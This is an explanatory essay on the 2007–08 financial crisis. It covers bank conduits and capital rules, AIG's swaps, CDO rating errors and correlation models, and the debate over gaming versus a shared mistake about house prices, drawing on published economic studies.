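Banks could reduce their required capital further by keeping assets in a conduit, a separate company that a bank set up to buy assets with short-term debt called commercial paper. Conduits typically bought assets that took three to five years to pay off, many of them AAA securities, and borrowed for 30 days or less. By July 2007 they had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding in the American market, twice as much as in January 2004. Money market funds, the main buyers of this paper, considered it safe because banks guaranteed it.

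Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how the wording of the guarantee determined the capital requirement. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the conduit's assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay maturing paper only if the assets were not in default. Regulators saw this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash, and until 2004 they required no capital for it.

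In practice the two guarantees gave investors nearly the same protection. Banks defined default by slow-moving events, such as the asset's rating falling below investment grade or missed payments rising past a set level. The paper usually matured within a month, so worried investors could refuse to renew it and collect full payment from the bank before the assets were officially in default.

Regulators reconsidered the treatment of conduits after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar companies, collapsed in 2001. American accounting rules began to require banks to include conduits on their balance sheets, but in July 2004 bank regulators permanently exempted those assets from the usual risk-weighted capital requirement. Banks had to hold only a tenth of the normal capital against their liquidity guarantees to conduits. For $100 million of AAA securities, this came to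 $160,000, which a loss of 0.16 percent would use up.

American banks also had to meet a simpler test, which compared their capital with their total assets without any risk weights. A conduit's assets were left out of that total if accountants considered the conduit separate from the bank, which they did if the bank sold the conduit's "expected loss" to someone else. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Because past defaults had been rare, it came to about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets. A bank could therefore sell $100,000 of notes covering that loss, remove a $100 million conduit from its balance sheet, and still be responsible for almost all of the conduit's potential losses. Citigroup restructured two large conduits in this way.

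A bank would probably have had little reason to sell these notes if the capital test had measured its risk correctly. Acharya and colleagues present several kinds of evidence that banks also set up conduits mainly to save capital. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for a bank's other assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. In the United States and Europe, commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004, soon after the exemption, to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage lenders and other sponsors with looser capital rules showed no such increase.

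Banks with less capital also used conduits more. Among 126 large banks between 2000 and 2006, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper averaged about 25 percent of its equity. That figure was about 10 percentage points lower for banks whose ratio of equity to total assets was one standard deviation (2.6 percentage points) higher. There was no such relation for credit guarantees, which saved no capital, so it is less likely that banks with little equity simply wanted more assets of every kind.

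The official capital ratio, which uses risk weights, had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to banks' use of conduits. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law. A bank short of capital could use a conduit to keep its official ratio up, so the ratio no longer showed the shortage. The plain ratio of equity to assets was more informative because regulators relied on it less.

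A rough calculation suggests that conduits would not have been worthwhile without the lower capital requirement. Two banks that published their income from conduits, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, earned about 0.10 percent a year on the amounts they guaranteed. If a bank had to hold 8 percent capital against those amounts, and capital cost 5 percentage points more than borrowing, the extra cost would be 0.40 percent a year, leaving a loss of about 0.30 percent. Two banks are a small sample, and the cost of capital is an assumption, but income would have to be four times as high for the bank to break even.

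When many investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper in August 2007, the risk returned to the banks. By the end of 2008, only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity or credit guarantee. There are no public data on how much the conduits' assets lost. If they lost 5 to 15 percent, the sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost at most about $5 billion.

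Some banks were far more exposed to their conduits than others. If the 30 largest bank sponsors had held 8 percent capital against their conduits, they would have needed another $69 billion, or about 6 percent of their existing capital. But Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $12.5 billion of conduit paper and $1.3 billion of capital. It needed a rescue on 17 August 2007, eight days after the trouble began. Even an 8 percent requirement might not have covered losses like Sachsen's, so its main benefit would have been to discourage banks from setting up conduits.

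### AIG's swaps

European banks also reduced their capital requirements by buying credit default swaps from the American insurer AIG. The seller of a swap receives a regular fee and compensates the buyer if a particular debt defaults. AIG sold many of these swaps through a French bank it owned, so the debts they covered qualified for the 20 percent weight that the Basel agreement gave to anything guaranteed by a bank in a developed country.

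Suppose a European bank has made €100 million of corporate loans, for which it must hold €8 million of capital. It bears the first €10 million of losses and buys a swap to cover the remaining €90 million. The swap reduces the capital required for the covered part from €7.2 million to €1.44 million. The bank can use the €5.76 million it saves to support new loans without selling the old ones.

AIG's annual report for 2007 put this business at $379 billion of its $527 billion in swaps on the safest layers of various pools. AIG stated that the banks were buying capital relief rather than protection from losses they expected. The risk weight depended on the type of company giving the guarantee, not on how much it had already promised to others, though regulators might reply that the guarantee was real and made the loans safer. If AIG failed, many European banks would need more capital at the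 same time.

Much of the damage that brought AIG close to bankruptcy in September 2008 came from its swaps on the senior tranches of CDOs, worth about $78 billion at the end of 2007. These swaps let a bank keep a senior tranche and collect its interest while AIG took on the risk of default. The larger group of swaps that provided capital relief mostly covered corporate loans and good-quality mortgages, and did not cause AIG's near-bankruptcy.

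### Why banks kept the senior tranches

The most senior tranche of a CDO was usually by far the largest, and it paid the least interest. Few investors wanted so much of it at that rate. A bank that could borrow cheaply and needed little capital to hold the tranche was a natural owner, but the 2001 rule can't fully explain why banks kept these tranches. Of the three large holders mentioned earlier, only Citigroup was an American commercial bank. Merrill Lynch was an investment bank, and UBS's main regulators were Swiss. The rule also didn't cover much of what large banks held for trading. They calculated the capital they needed for those assets using their own models of how much market prices might move.

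Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, tested several explanations using data on 231 American banks. Banks didn't publish their holdings of these tranches, so the three economists estimated them from the banks' regulatory capital reports. They took the securities each bank reported at risk weights of 20 and 50 percent, subtracted those with government backing, and added estimates for holdings in trading accounts and conduits.

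Most banks held hardly any. The median was less than 0.2 percent of a bank's assets at the end of 2006. Citigroup's holdings, including its conduits, were 10.7 percent, or about $201 billion. JP Morgan's were 4.25 percent. Citigroup's common equity was only 6.3 percent of its assets, so a loss of 60 percent on these holdings would have wiped it out. (The totals include safer assets, such as securities backed by car loans and credit cards, and count everything in the conduits.)

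If lower capital requirements had been enough to make banks buy AAA tranches, the typical bank should have held more of them than it did. Erel and colleagues also found that banks active in securitization were not especially close to the minimum capital ratio, but this is weak evidence against the capital explanation. As Acharya and colleagues pointed out, a bank that uses highly rated securities to improve its ratio will seem to have capital to spare. The ratio of total assets to capital, which ignores risk weights, is a better test, and it also had no clear relation to holdings. The evidence that banks were trying to save capital is therefore much stronger for conduits than for securities on their own balance sheets.

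Whether a bank securitized loans itself did predict its holdings. The 49 banks that did so held about 1.5 percent more of their assets in highly rated tranches than other banks of similar size. They held no more government-backed mortgage securities than other banks, so a general preference for mortgages doesn't explain the difference. Difficulty selling tranches doesn't seem to explain it either. Total holdings rose sharply in 2007 as buyers disappeared, but bank assets grew too, and the share in these tranches stayed roughly constant. Many of the holdings also date from before 2007, when selling was easy. The test is least reliable for CDOs, because banks didn't have to report the CDOs in their trading accounts until 2008. Unsold CDO tranches could have accumulated there without appearing in the estimates.

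Another possibility is that banks kept some of the securities to reassure buyers. A seller usually does this by keeping the riskiest tranche, but that wouldn't reassure someone buying the senior tranche. In the earlier example of two bonds, the senior claim is riskier if the bonds always default together, while the junior claim, which fails if either bond defaults, is safer because its chance of failing drops from 19 percent to 10 percent. A bank that kept the junior claim would therefore benefit if bonds defaulted together, which is what senior investors had to fear. Keeping the senior tranche was more convincing and required far less capital.

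*Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2011), an early version of the same research, concluded that the evidence supported this explanation. The later version was more cautious, saying the data couldn't distinguish it from other explanations, such as unsold inventory or a securitizer's familiarity with the product. That caution seems right because the data don't show which tranches a bank created and which it bought. It is also hard to reassure buyers with holdings that don't appear in public reports, although bankers could have told their clients about them.

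Bankers may have thought the securities were safe. Before the crisis, banks with large holdings were no riskier than others by the usual measures, such as leverage and the volatility of their profits, once Erel and colleagues accounted for size and other characteristics. Their chief executives also had no greater incentive to take risks, as you would expect if managers saw the tranches as a dull, safe investment. From July 2007 to the end of 2008, the fifth of banks with the largest holdings had stock returns about 14 percentage points lower than those with the smallest. But the study had no data on the pay of traders, who might have cared more about this year's bonus than about a distant loss. Erel and colleagues also note that nobody can tell from public data whether the banks' risk models were wrong.

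The same question applies to the conduits. In an earlier draft of their paper, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010) acknowledged that managers might have ignored the guarantees' risk because of poor risk management or short-term thinking, but still thought the guarantees' structure pointed to a desire to save capital.

Banks probably guaranteed conduits both because they believed the securities were safe and because they wanted to save capital. If a conduit earned 0.10 percent a year, a manager who expected its assets to lose more than that would have had no reason to guarantee them, however little capital the guarantee required, unless the manager expected someone else to pay for the losses. But even a manager who was sure the assets were safe would not have guaranteed them if the bank had needed 8 percent capital, because the capital would have cost more than the conduit earned.

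## How did small errors in each measure add up to large ones?

A bank that bought an AAA tranche of a CDO relied on a rating that the agency had worked out from the ratings of other securities. Those ratings depended on a default model and on whatever the borrower and lender had put in the loan file. Most of the distortions at these steps were moderate, yet Cordell and colleagues estimate that at least half of the lower-ranking AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs lost everything.

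Errors can grow in three ways as they pass along a chain. A firm can inherit a bias by treating the previous firm's output as fact. A step can be nonlinear, so a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. And several firms can make the same mistake, so errors that might have cancelled out add up instead.

### Errors that firms inherited

Suppose a loan has a 6 percent chance of default. The lender overstates the value of the house, the securitizer favours loans whose risk the rating model understates, and the rating agency makes an optimistic assumption. Each step makes the loan look 6 percent less likely to default than it did the step before. The final estimate is 6 × 0.94³, or about 5 percent.

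Inheritance alone therefore turned three small distortions into one modest error, about as large as the three combined. If the agency had erred by 6 percent in the cautious direction, the estimate would have been 5.6 percent. Honest errors can go either way, but all three firms did better when loans looked safer, so gaming pushed their errors in the same direction.

The rating agencies' internal organization made it likely that errors in one rating would carry over into the next. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed people who had built, rated and traded these securities, explains in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) that Moody's, S&P and Fitch each had one group for mortgage securities and another for CDOs. When CDOs began to buy mortgage securities, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as inputs and analysed only the structure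 built on top of them. If a BBB rating was too generous, the error went into the CDO model.

The CDO groups also carried over older assumptions. When S&P introduced new CDO software in 2001, it had too few corporate defaults on record to estimate default correlation well. It set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that S&P chose 0.3 partly because it gave ratings similar to those from the older rules of thumb. The groups then treated CDOs of mortgage securities largely as another kind of corporate CDO.

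### How a second round of tranches magnifies an error

*The Dark Magic of Structured Finance*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, works through a simple example of how small errors are magnified, taken from Robert Pozen's book *Too Big To Save*. A pool contains 100 loans, each of which pays either $1 or nothing. Each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, independent of the others. The securitizer issues 100 ranked claims of $1 each. The tenth claim from the bottom pays in full if nine or fewer loans default and pays nothing otherwise.

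If *p* is the chance that a loan defaults, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the tenth claim fails is

*T*(*p*) = 1 − Σ C(100, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 9,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* loans from 100. For *p* = 0.05, this gives 0.0282.

The tenth claims from 100 such pools can be combined in a new pool, which is then divided in the same way. The tenth claim on the new pool fails if ten or more of the old claims fail. Its chance of failing is *T*(*T*(*p*)) = *T*(0.0282) = 0.00054. The table shows what happens if the true chance of default on each loan is 6 percent.

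| | Loans default 5% of the time | Loans default 6% of the time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 5% | 6% | 1.2 times |
| Tenth claim on a pool of loans | 2.82% | 7.75% | 2.7 times |
| Tenth claim on a pool of tenth claims | 0.05% | 24.7% | About 450 times |

The reason is how close the average number of failures comes to the ten, out of 100 old claims, needed to hurt the new claim. At 5 percent, an average of 2.8 fail, which is far short of ten. At 6 percent, an average of 7.75 fail, so a little bad luck is enough to reach ten. Together, the three 6 percent distortions in the earlier example would have produced this error, though each was too small to look scandalous.

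The example also shows that errors do more harm when every pool shares them than when they offset each other. If half of the 100 pools contain loans with a 4 percent chance of default and the other half contain loans with a 6 percent chance, the average matches the model's assumption of 5 percent, and the tenth claim on the second pool fails only 0.9 percent of the time. If all 100 pools contain the 6 percent loans, that claim fails 24.7 percent of the time.

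Uncertainty alone should have made analysts more cautious. An analyst who thinks that 5 and 6 percent are equally likely should average the two results in the last row and report a 12.4 percent chance of failure, even though the best guess about the loans has risen only from 5 to 5.5 percent. Coval and colleagues recommend allowing for uncertainty in this way and note that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA.

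### Is the example misleading?

Waldmann, in *Find the Mistake*, objected strongly to Pozen's example. Real defaults are not independent, since a recession or a fall in house prices affects many borrowers at once. The example also depends on choosing the tenth claim. The eighth claim on the first pool is risky at either default rate (it fails 12.8 or 25.2 percent of the time), and the twelfth is fairly safe at either (0.4 or 1.7 percent). If the second pool were made of twelfth claims, its tenth claim would fail less than once in 100,000 times, even at the 6 percent default rate.

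Waldmann argues more broadly that dividing up a pool doesn't create losses. If 6 loans out of 100 default instead of 5, investors as a group lose one more dollar in a hundred, however the claims are arranged. A few thin claims may go from safe to worthless, but they are a small part of the total. A small error in the estimated default rate can produce huge losses only if people have made large side bets on those claims, and then the people on the other side of those bets must have made huge gains.

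Waldmann thinks underestimating the correlation between defaults was a much more important error. A change to Pozen's example shows why. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of a good future, in which each loan defaults with probability 4 percent, and a 10 percent chance of a bad one, in which each loan defaults with probability 14 percent. The average is still 5 percent, so the model's estimate of each loan's risk is correct.

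The tenth claim on a pool now fails 9.7 percent of the time instead of 2.82 percent. The tenth claim on the second pool, which was almost perfectly safe under the independent model, fails 10 percent of the time, as does the eightieth, because nearly all of the old claims fail together in the bad future. A second round of pooling gives almost no protection here, and the choice of claim now makes little difference.

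### A simulation with correlated defaults

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. Defaults were correlated within each pool, with a correlation of 0.20, but independent between pools.

Each pool had three tranches. The junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 percent of the pool, the middle tranche absorbed losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. The 40 middle tranches were then combined into a new pool, which was divided at the same points. A mortgage CDO corresponds to this second round, because the BBB securities it buys are already tranches of loan pools.

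With these settings, the first-round middle tranche had a 2.07 percent chance of default and was rated BBB−, while the second-round middle tranche was rated AAA. The table shows how the ratings change if the correlation within pools or the bonds' chance of default is higher than the analyst thought. It omits the plus and minus signs from the ratings.

| Tranche | Original settings | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% | Default risk 7.5% | Default risk 10% | Default risk 12.5% |
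|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC | CC |
| First-round senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second-round middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale |
| Second-round senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

When the bonds' default risk doubles to 10 percent, the first-round senior tranche loses only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff, while the first-round middle tranche loses 8 percent. The senior tranche's rating still falls because the grades at the top of the scale are close together. By Fitch's figures, the ten investment grades cover annual default rates from 0.02 to 0.75 percent.

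The second-round middle tranche loses half of its expected payoff and falls from AAA to below the rating scale. Even a rise in default risk to 7.5 percent, which would lower the bonds' own rating by only two notches, would take this tranche from AAA to BBB. The second-round senior tranche keeps its AAA rating through most of the tests, then drops to B when default risk goes from 10 to 12.5 percent. Someone who tested it only against moderate errors would have concluded that it was very safe.

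That apparent strength depends on treating the 40 pools as unrelated. If the pools tended to fail together, the second-round senior tranche would have much less protection. The simulation therefore overstates the safety of second-round tranches, because it leaves out the correlation between pools, which mattered most for mortgages.

### Pools that fail together

Hull (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Securitization of Subprime Mortgages*, describes a model, developed with Alan White, that allows pools to be related. A mortgage *i* in pool *j* defaults if

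√(*αρ*) *M* + √((1 − *α*)*ρ*) *P*ⱼ + √(1 − *ρ*) *Z*ᵢⱼ < *K*.

*M* is luck that affects every mortgage in the country, *P*ⱼ is luck that affects one pool, and *Z*ᵢⱼ is luck that affects one mortgage. In the simplest version, all three are independent and normally distributed. The threshold *K* is set to give the right average default rate, *ρ* is the correlation within a pool, and *α* is the share of that correlation that comes from national conditions. If *α* is 0, the pools are unrelated, as in the simulation by Coval and colleagues. If *α* is 1, all the pools do equally well or badly.

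Hull and White asked how much subordination a tranche would need to keep its chance of loss over five years below 0.1 percent, in line with the record of AAA bonds. For an ordinary pool of subprime mortgages with a correlation of 0.10 and an expected default rate of 5 to 10 percent, the tranche needed between 6 and 9.4 percent. In the harshest version of their model, which made extreme events more likely and assumed lower recoveries in bad times, it needed 27 to 37 percent. Real AAA tranches usually had 15 to 25 percent. Hull concludes that, by the agencies' published criteria, these ratings were "not totally unreasonable".

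The results were different for CDOs. The next table shows the subordination that an AAA tranche needs if the CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each of which absorbs losses between 4 and 5 percent of its own pool. It uses the simplest version of the model and the same correlation of 0.10.

| Share of the correlation that is national (*α*) | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected default rate 5% | 5.3% | 16.1% | 36.2% | 66.3% | 98.3% |
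| Expected default rate 10% | 29.7% | 62.3% | 89.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Cordell and colleagues found that in CDOs made mainly from BBB securities, the junior AAA tranche had average subordination of 25 percent. That is enough only in the first two columns of the upper row. Hull argues that the agencies should have assumed a high value of *α*, because studies of corporate defaults and stock prices show that correlations rise in bad times, which an AAA rating is supposed to cover. *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages* (Hull and White, 2010) concluded that AAA ratings on these CDOs could not be justified.

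The rating agencies' own criteria helped make the pools alike. The agencies gave better ratings to mortgage pools whose loans were spread around the country, so pools from different securitizers covered much the same places. The loans in a pool were also usually recent, so securities issued around the same time contained loans made in the same months. According to Cordell and colleagues, the agencies still gave CDOs credit for holding securities from different issuers.

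Thin BBB tranches made this worse. An ordinary BBB bond that defaults usually pays back something, while a tranche that covers losses from 4 to 5 percent has nothing left once the pool loses 5 percent. In this example, a CDO holds only such tranches, and its AAA tranche has 25 percent subordination. If every underlying pool loses 4.25 percent, each BBB tranche loses a quarter of its value and the AAA investors lose nothing. If every pool loses 5 percent, only 0.75 percentage points more, the AAA investors lose everything.

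Hull considers the limiting case, in which the BBB tranches are extremely thin and their pools always suffer the same losses. Either all of those tranches survive or none do, so every claim on the CDO, from the most junior to the most senior, has the same risk as the BBB securities and should have the same BBB rating.

### What happened to the 727 CDOs

Cordell and colleagues estimated investors' losses on each of the 727 mortgage CDOs. For deals that had closed, they compared each tranche's original value with the principal investors had received. For the rest, they added up the losses to date, estimated the value of the remaining assets and ran the result through each deal's payment rules. They put total write-downs at $420 billion, or 65 percent of the $641 billion issued. By March 2011, 71 percent of these write-downs had happened, so the total doesn't depend heavily on their forecasts.

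Deals issued from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20 and 29 percent, while those issued in 2007 lost 84 percent. Senior AAA tranches lost an average of 55 percent, junior AAA tranches 80 percent, and tranches at each lower rating over 90 percent.

The AAA tranches of CDOs did so badly because their subordination gave them much less protection than a similar amount gave AAA mortgage securities. The AAA tranches of subprime mortgage deals had average subordination of 23 percent, close to the 25 percent for junior AAA tranches of BBB-based CDOs. But the mortgage deals held loans backed by houses, while the CDOs held thin BBB slices of those deals. Losses of 8 percent on the mortgages would, on average, wipe out the BBB securities. In early 2007, most forecasts put lifetime losses on subprime deals at 3 to 5 percent. Cordell and colleagues calculated that losses had to reach five to eight times the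 expected level before the AAA mortgage securities lost any money. The CDOs could become worthless at only 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected level.

New Century's pool falls between these two thresholds. In late 2007, Ashcraft and Schuermann's milder projection was that the pool would lose 8.6 percent. That loss would be more than enough to destroy an average BBB security, but it is well below the 20.65 percent at which the pool's AAA investors would start to lose principal. The same loans could therefore leave one AAA security intact and ruin another AAA security that was two steps further from the borrower.

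### One bond in many CDOs

CDOs bought BBB securities and also sold credit default swaps on them, much as AIG did on other debts. When a CDO sold swaps, its investors received the fees and bore the losses as if the CDO had owned the securities. The supply of BBB securities was limited, but any number of swaps could refer to the same one.

Cordell and colleagues traced each security through the CDOs by its identification number and found that 5,496 subprime BBB securities appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, almost seven times each on average. Securities with an original value of $64 billion became $140 billion of CDO collateral. Reuse was heaviest near the peak of the boom. Securities issued in the first half of 2006 had an original value of $9 billion and became $34 billion of collateral. Across all 727 CDOs, swaps made up $201 billion of the collateral. Almost all of these swaps date from after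 mid-2005, when an industry body introduced a standard contract.

Abacus 2007-AC1, a CDO over which the Securities and Exchange Commission later sued Goldman Sachs, contained only swaps. It held 90 of them, each for $22.2 million, totaling $2 billion. The mortgage securities they were based on had been worth $1.24 billion when issued.

CDOs also bought each other's debt. By value, 58 to 74 percent of CDO tranches rated from BBB to AA went into other CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that dealers generally kept the rest because they couldn't sell it. Cordell and colleagues infer that almost nobody outside the business bought any CDO debt rated below AAA. The investors who would lose money first, and so had the most reason to examine the collateral, were largely other CDOs.

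Putting the same securities into many CDOs made the shared mistake larger. Holding two CDOs that contain the same security doesn't diversify the risk of that security, however low the correlation between different securities. The agencies rated one deal at a time, and Cordell and colleagues point out that this gave them little chance to see how often the same securities appeared in other deals.

Waldmann said that a small change in defaults could cause huge losses only if there were side bets, and swaps were such bets. Because the buyer of protection on a swap gained whatever the CDO lost, $420 billion overstates the net cost to investors. If the swaps lost value at the same rate as everything else, protection buyers gained about $130 billion of the amount written down. The $420 billion also includes some double counting, because about $75 billion of the collateral consisted of tranches of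 other CDOs or swaps on them, and a loss on one of these could appear in both deals.

The losses still did enormous damage because financial institutions bore them. By early 2009, these institutions had written down more than half a trillion dollars, including over $200 billion from CDOs of this kind, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. Yet the CDO market was only about a ninth the size of the market for the underlying private-label mortgage securities.

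### How much of this was gaming?

An honest analyst could have made serious errors too. *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations* (Heitfield, 2008) assumed that the standard model was correct and that the analyst only had to estimate its settings from past data. For one senior tranche, using a correlation of 15 percent when the true correlation was 20 percent made the tranche look less than half as risky as it was.

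Heitfield then gave the analyst about as much data as Moody's had on corporate bonds, including useful information about companies that hadn't defaulted. For a senior tranche of a CDO of high-quality bonds, likely estimates of the default risk still ranged from less than half the true value to more than double it. For a single bond with a similar risk, estimates were usually within about a third of the true value. Analysts of subprime mortgages had a much shorter history to work from.

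Errors of this sort can make a tranche look too risky or too safe. If the errors had been independent across deals, investors with many CDOs would have had some cautious ratings among the generous ones. But the agencies applied much the same model to every deal, so a wrong correlation assumption affected hundreds of CDOs in the same direction. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between the three largest groups of AAA tranches, each rated by a different combination of agencies.

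Individual dealers' results are also consistent with a shared mistake. Cordell and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for contents and issue date, even the worst dealers' CDOs lost only about 8 percentage points more than those of small dealers. Deals from 2007 lost 47 points more than those from 1999 and 2000. The dealers with the worst records were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, all of which suffered large losses on CDOs themselves. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which had bet against the mortgage market, did not produce significantly worse CDOs than the small dealers.

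There is also good evidence of gaming. Cordell and colleagues found that AAA tranches that paid higher interest suffered larger write-downs, even after controlling for the deal's assets, its year and the tranche's subordination. This suggests that CDO assets were chosen for their yield, as Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also found. Chernenko (2017), in *The Front Men of Wall Street*, found that specialized CDO managers, who had no other business that a bad reputation could hurt, bought low-quality securities that the CDO's own arranger had underwritten. These securities performed significantly worse than others that looked the same on paper. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, also blames underwriters, along with poor mortgages from 2006 and 2007 and models with imprecise inputs.

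Hull's figures allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. If the expected default rate is 5 percent and 25 percent of the default correlation is national, the AAA tranche needs 16 percent subordination, well below the 25 percent that CDOs had. If the true default rate is 10 percent, the tranche needs 62 percent. If the default rate is right but 75 percent of the correlation is national, it needs 66 percent, so either error alone is enough to invalidate the AAA rating.

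Doubling the default rate is realistic, since the model that Rajan and colleagues tested missed more than half of the defaults on loans from 2004. But gaming accounts for only part of that error. Some came from lenders who stopped collecting soft information without falsifying anything, and for later loans much of it came from falling house prices. The error in the correlation didn't require gaming. S&P chose its correlation figure for corporate debt in 2001, when CDOs of mortgage securities were still a small business.

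The four or five distortions therefore contributed unequally to the losses. Through the first round of securitization, the errors mostly added up, and the senior tranches had enough protection to absorb many of them. The errors were greatly magnified at one step, when CDOs turned BBB tranches into AAA debt on the assumption that the tranches would not fail together.

Gaming helped determine how much money passed through that step. A mistaken correlation estimate does little harm if few securities depend on it. But MacKenzie argues that rating the CDOs in two stages created an arbitrage, a chance to profit from the difference between two ways of valuing much the same thing. The larger the agencies' mistake, the more profitable this became. Cordell and colleagues count about $15 billion in issuance of these CDOs in 2001 and $232 billion in 2006. Many of the bankers probably thought they had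 found real diversification, but they were still selecting the securities whose risk the models understated most.

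## Was the cause faulty measures or a shared mistake about house prices?

Bankers who lost money on their own CDOs may simply have expected house prices to keep rising, like almost everyone they dealt with, and made reasonable decisions on that basis. Foote, Gerardi and Willen make the fullest case for this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). They argue that twelve facts about the mortgage market refute the popular story that insiders deceived borrowers and investors. In their view, the boom was a bubble, and the workings of the mortgage market explain it no better than they explain the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s.

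Some other economists blame a run on short-term funding for most of the damage, and others argue that loose lending itself pushed up house prices. These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms gamed their measures | Misreported loans default more than others with the same recorded numbers, and buyers don't know which they are | Buyers could have forecast the losses from the recorded numbers if they had known what house prices would do |
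| Everyone was too optimistic about house prices | Forecasts are accurate once they include actual house prices, insiders lose money too, and defaults rise among all kinds of borrowers | Insiders hid what they knew, or some lenders' loans did much worse than others' in the same places |
| Investors ran on short-term funding | Prices fall much further than the eventual losses justify, even for assets unrelated to housing | Prices fall only as far as the eventual losses justify |
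| Loose credit raised house prices | Prices rise and then fall most where lenders loosened most, even if local demand was no stronger | Lending follows house prices and never leads them |

### The case for a shared mistake

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much a pool of new subprime loans would lose under five assumptions about house prices. The table combines the three favourable ones.

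| House prices in the next few years | Probability Lehman assigned | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by roughly 5 to 11 percent a year | 80% | 1 to 6% |
| Stay flat | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5 percent a year | 5% | 17.1% |

With these probabilities, the expected loss is at most 7.3 percent, slightly less than the 8 percent that would wipe out a typical BBB security. Someone who ruled out the favourable scenarios and thought the two bad ones equally likely would have expected a loss of 14.1 percent. House prices fell faster than in Lehman's worst scenario. By 2012 the forecast loss on similar deals was about 22 percent, which Foote and colleagues consider consistent with Lehman's estimates. The analysts knew what would happen if prices fell, but thought a fall was unlikely.

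They had little historical reason for such confidence. The economist Robert Shiller calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Well into 2007, JPMorgan's analysts still expected a quick recovery.

Investors also had plenty of data. Prospectuses gave the distribution of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, and issuers published each loan's payment record every month. A four-letter code showed what the lender had checked. SIVA, for example, meant the borrower had stated an income without proof but the lender had verified the borrower's assets. Investors therefore knew when they were buying loans made without proof of income.

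Foote and colleagues compare these investors to someone buying a used car with a broken odometer. A buyer who can't check the mileage assumes the worst and offers very little. If investors had worried about careless lenders, they should have done the same, and the market should have shrunk, but it grew rapidly. Expected rises in house prices would explain this growth, because an investor who is sure the house will gain value doesn't need to know much about the borrower.

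Many of the practices that critics blame were also old. In 1990 Fannie Mae reported that borrowers had provided little or no documentation for 30 to 35 percent of the loans it insured. That year a journalist complained that lenders were selling such loans to unsuspecting investors. The rising payments on loans like New Century's did not cause most of the foreclosures either. Of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent had the same monthly payment when they first fell behind as when they took out the loan.

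The strongest evidence against deception is that insiders lost so much money. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had invested their own money in two of the firm's hedge funds that failed. Foote and colleagues calculate that if lenders had kept a 5 percent share of every subprime loan made in 2006 and 2007, they would together have lost about $14 billion. Eight institutions each actually lost more than that.

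The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages before, made $15 billion by betting against subprime securities, more than anyone else. He had noticed that house prices rose by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7 percent a year after that, and would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to their trend. But Michael Burry, another outsider who made a fortune from such bets, searched hundreds of prospectuses for the worst pools, which would have been a waste of time if only house prices mattered.

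### What did the mortgage securities lose?

Ospina and Uhlig (2018) raise a different objection in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*. They followed 143,232 private-label securities, almost the whole market, and added up investors' losses through the end of 2013. AAA securities lost only about 2.3 percent on average, and AAA securities backed by subprime loans lost about 0.4 percent. The table uses their detailed results, where the AAA average is slightly lower.

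| Securities issued up to 2008 | Original value | Share lost by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, all types | $4,402 billion | 2.2% |
| AAA, subprime | $980 billion | 0.4% |
| AAA, prime | $1,173 billion | 1.3% |
| AAA, Alt-A | $1,210 billion | 6.5% |
| AA | $264 billion | 33.1% |
| A | $145 billion | 38.8% |
| BBB | $102 billion | 46.9% |
| Below BBB | $53 billion | 52.6% |

Total losses were under $350 billion, though the Institute for New Economic Thinking puts foreclosure losses from 2007 to 2012 at $500 billion. An investor who bought AAA securities at face value and held them earned between 2.4 and 3.3 percent a year, not far below the 3 to 4 percent that ten-year government bonds paid in 2008. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that bad ratings on these securities are unlikely to have caused a worldwide crisis.

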